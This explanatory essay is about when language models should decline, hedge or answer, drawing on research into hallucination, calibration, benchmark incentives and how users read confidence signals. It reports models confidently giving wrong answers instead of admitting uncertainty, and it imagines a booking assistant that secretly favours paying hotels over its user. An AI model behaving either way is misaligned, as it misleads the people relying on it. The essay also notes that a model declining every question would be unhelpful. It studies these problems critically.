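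Declining to answer some questions can reduce the number a system gets right. In a simple example, two systems take the same 100-question test. System X answers every question and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System Y answers 70, getting 66 right and 4 wrong, and declines the other 30. X gives more right answers, but Y is right 94% of the time when it answers, so someone who has to act on an answer may prefer Y.

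Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and declining earns nothing. X then scores 80 − 20*c* and Y scores 66 − 4*c*. Y gives 14 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones than X, so it does better when 16*c* is greater than 14, or when *c* is above 0.875. In a pub quiz with no penalty for mistakes, X wins by 14 points. If the questions are about doses of medicine and *c* is 9, X scores −100 and Y scores 30.

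The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A system should therefore answer only if *p* is above 50% when the penalty *c* is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, to both main stages of training.

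In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to decline at that stage. But they measure progress largely with tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In such a test *c* is zero, so even a random date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies out of ten, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up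 facts.

Training models on human ratings, as developers often do, may make this worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Scoring models only on right answers is rather like paying dentists by the filling. A developer who wants to release a more careful model has a reason not to, because the model would fall in the rankings. Jones would remove the competing consideration for dentists, and Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for models. They would keep the existing tests but deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. A model that declined to answer at the right times would then rise in the rankings.

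### How well models mark their limits

Systems X and Y have real counterparts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, but it declined 63.2% and so got only 20.8% wrong. It is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

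When both models were instructed to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. They were therefore about equally competent, and under ordinary conditions they differed mainly in how well they showed the limits of their competence, as Rui and Ines did. GPT-5-mini still did this poorly compared with Rui, because most of the answers it gave when it could decline were wrong.

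The *Nature* paper also tests a simple way to make larger models decline more often. Each model answers every question twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they conflict. The published scores imply roughly these results:

| Model | Right and wrong without the check | Right and wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% |
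| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some right ones, so a company that wanted the highest accuracy score would have a reason to leave it out.

In another part of the experiment, the instructions stated how the test would score mistakes and abstentions. The models declined more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. When the scoring made it worth answering only above 75% confidence, all four models, without the check, scored worse than if they had declined every question, because fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They also scored worse than if they had declined every question when the threshold was 90%.

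The confidence percentages that models state have not been a better guide. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, measures how far those percentages are from the models' accuracy. According to the *Nature* paper, around mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%, and none answered as many as 30% of the questions correctly.

Companies have released stronger models since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of the system card, or published testing report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own hard factual questions, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got 27% wrong. That is a large gain in competence over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which got 41% right, but Mythos Preview was unsure about only about a third of the questions it didn't get right.

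Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from putting more facts into models. Developers have done less to help models distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. Adding facts is certainly useful. If Ines learned legal vocabulary, Paul could start sending her contracts, but he would still need her to tell him what she hadn't learned yet.

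Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how often they guess. On the test AA-Omniscience, a model's hallucination rate is the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't get right. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Differences this large suggest that how often a model guesses depends a lot on how the company trains it, and not just on the limits of the technology.

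The subject area also matters. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking them to classify 200 microbial species that don't exist. The instructions let them answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. They did so 66% of the time overall and made up an answer about 34% of the time, but the share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

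GPT-5 declined to answer 97.5% of the questions about invented species, though it had answered 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. Recognizing that a name is completely unfamiliar is presumably easier than judging a half-remembered fact. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, did best. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) suggests why less knowledge can sometimes help. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. Because a model's caution about microbes is a poor guide to its caution about dates, these results support Jones's requirement that signals of competence be about particular domains.

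### Declining or hedging

Some of the remaining errors may be hard to remove by declining to answer. Researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect discrimination would give 100%. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues review, the figure is mostly between 70% and 85%.

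They simulate a well-calibrated system that gets 75 questions in 100 right, with discrimination of 71%. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75. Even with discrimination of 85%, it would have to withhold about 28% of them. System Y, which gave up only 14 of X's 80 right answers, would be hard to build.

Yona and colleagues therefore recommend hedging. The system would give a doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful instead of withholding it. Paul could then use a doubtful translation as a draft and ask someone to check it. The hedge has to vary with the answer, because a warning on every answer is as useless as a confidence of 60% on every answer. For example, a chatbot's notice under the text box that it can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

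Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should follow its own uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They think developers can achieve this even if models never become good at detecting their own mistakes, because the words need to match only the model's state, not the facts.

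For the same reason, it falls short of what Jones asks for. D'Cruz's newly qualified lawyer would give the same sincere assurance tomorrow but would still be a bad judge of his own competence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will reduce them. That may be right, but if a user acts on a confident wrong answer, it doesn't help them that the model would have given the same answer again.

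### Predicting success at a task

People now also ask models to carry out tasks, and they need a signal of whether the model can do the task before it starts. If Owen's agent can't get his rail fare refunded, he would like to find out before the deadline for claims.

A model that marks its limits well on factual questions might still do this badly, because a long task has many steps that can go wrong. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, it has about a 67% chance of getting them all right. The agent could be perfectly calibrated about each step and still mislead Owen by telling him that the whole job should be straightforward.

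Testing this is simple in principle. The agent states its chance of success before each of several hundred tasks, and the tester compares these forecasts with the results. Asking again halfway through each task would also help. A good plumber may not know how bad a leak is until she has lifted the floorboards, but she should then revise her estimate.

The usual scoring discourages such candour here as well. SWE-bench, an influential programming test, gives an agent credit if its software repair works. As the *Nature* paper points out, the test scores a faulty repair and a reply that expresses uncertainty as equally bad. The faulty repair is much worse for the programmer who has to use it, because she may lose a day before she discovers what is wrong.

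An agent also needs a measure of its own uncertainty to work well. Yona and colleagues note that an agent has to decide when to search, and how much weight to give the results when they conflict with what the agent has already learned. They report that current search agents do this poorly and overuse their tools.

### How people read the signals

Even a well-calibrated model helps only if people interpret its signals correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers separately measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

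The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Given one of each, it was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information the models contained about their own reliability.

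In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were much closer to the truth. This suggests that better wording would help, though the researchers reanalysed existing data and did not test a chatbot that chose its words this way. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are all old now, but people's reading habits have probably changed less.

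However, participants in the multiple-choice part of the study also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose no more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most of them didn't know the subjects, so even when warned that the model might be wrong, they had no better basis for choosing. Rui's warning about contracts came with a lawyer's number, and a chatbot's warning would likewise be more useful with, for example, a link to the relevant law or the name of an advice service.

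Unsurprisingly, length and fluency mislead people. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people form impressions of others' competence and character from very few cues, and do the same with machines. Developers who make a system more accurate therefore can't ensure that people will trust it.

Jones's idea of standing channels helps explain what goes wrong. A person who can write three clear paragraphs about blood pressure tablets has usually studied medicine. We infer the same competence when a chatbot writes them, even though it can write clearly about anything. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that models' overconfidence, especially when they are asked to play an expert, may lead people to trust wrong answers.

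Cues can also make people trust a system too little. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Losing trust this way is often reasonable with a person, such as an accountant who can't add, but a model's abilities don't follow the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and some gave answers as high as 7. Language models make this mistake partly because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so it is a poor reason to reject what they write about employment law.

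The trust people report may not match how they act. Everett and colleagues describe a study in several countries in which participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but the AI advice changed their minds about as much as the human advice did. Someone might therefore agree with a chatbot's warning that its answer is doubtful and still follow the answer.

### Who provides the evidence

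A richly trustworthy person has to correct false impressions of herself, including those she didn't create. A chatbot can do some of this in its answers, but the company that runs it decides what the advertisements promise, whether the chatbot has a human name, and whether users see any measure of confidence. The company can also replace the model overnight. Someone who tested last year's version and learned what it couldn't do may underestimate the new version, or trust it with something it does worse than the old one.

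In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, who all worked for Google, argue that users are trusting both the assistant and its developers. Users may expect each to be competent and to be aligned with the users' own values and interests. The paper recommends gathering evidence at three levels.

The first is the design of the assistant. Developers should test it throughout development and keep monitoring it after release. They should also study how people use it, since testing the model alone won't reveal that users take its friendly manner as a sign of skill. Manzini and colleagues would keep some humanlike features. They think a friendly AI tutor might encourage children to work at their calculus without giving them false beliefs about what it can do.

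The second level is the developer's own practices, which matter because no one can foresee everything a design will do. Large models sometimes gain abilities unexpectedly, and assistants may face situations that no laboratory test covered, such as several assistants competing for the same concert tickets on behalf of different users. So users need evidence about how the developer looks for problems and how it responds to them.

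At the third level, norms, regulations and outside bodies act as "custodians of public trust". Manzini and colleagues think this is necessary because developers know far more than users about how an assistant works and which safety checks it has had. Outside bodies can examine what users can't, and they have less reason to exaggerate than developers do. But Manzini and colleagues regard documents from any of the three levels as signals of trustworthiness, not proof, and some of these signals are easy to fake.

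The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Articles 13 and 15 require companies that provide high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy and known limitations in its instructions for use. The duty was set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding benefit claims.

Such instructions could be accurate and still mislead Greg, the caseworker, about Nadia's benefit claim if they gave only the model's overall accuracy. The Act also requires them to include, where appropriate, the system's performance on specific groups of people. That would help if the vendor had thought to test claims like hers separately. But the instructions go to the agency that uses the system, so Nadia may never see them.

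### Competence without responsiveness

Nearly all of this evidence is about competence. Ines would get full marks for her letters on a translation test, and she could predict those marks perfectly, but the test wouldn't show that she drops weekend jobs when friends ring.

An assistant could mislead its users in the same way. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but the assistant is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid its developer. It might be perfectly calibrated about the hotels, so that when it was 90% confident a room was quiet, it was right nine times out of ten. She would still be wrong to count on it to choose the best room for her.

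We could ask a system to predict what it will do, not just what it can do. A booking assistant that warned users how often it would choose a paying hotel would be more honest, and they could go elsewhere. But predicting its own behaviour accurately isn't enough to make a system trustworthy either, since one that declined every question would be as honest as the unreliable flatmate and just as unhelpful.

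The experiment with stated penalties comes closest to testing responsiveness, because the models declined to answer more often when the instructions set a higher penalty for mistakes. But people rarely state a penalty. A tester could instead pose as a mother asking how much medicine to give her feverish twelve-kilo child, then ask the same question as a novelist writing a scene. If the model is more careful with the mother about a dose it isn't sure of, its caution depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer could do.
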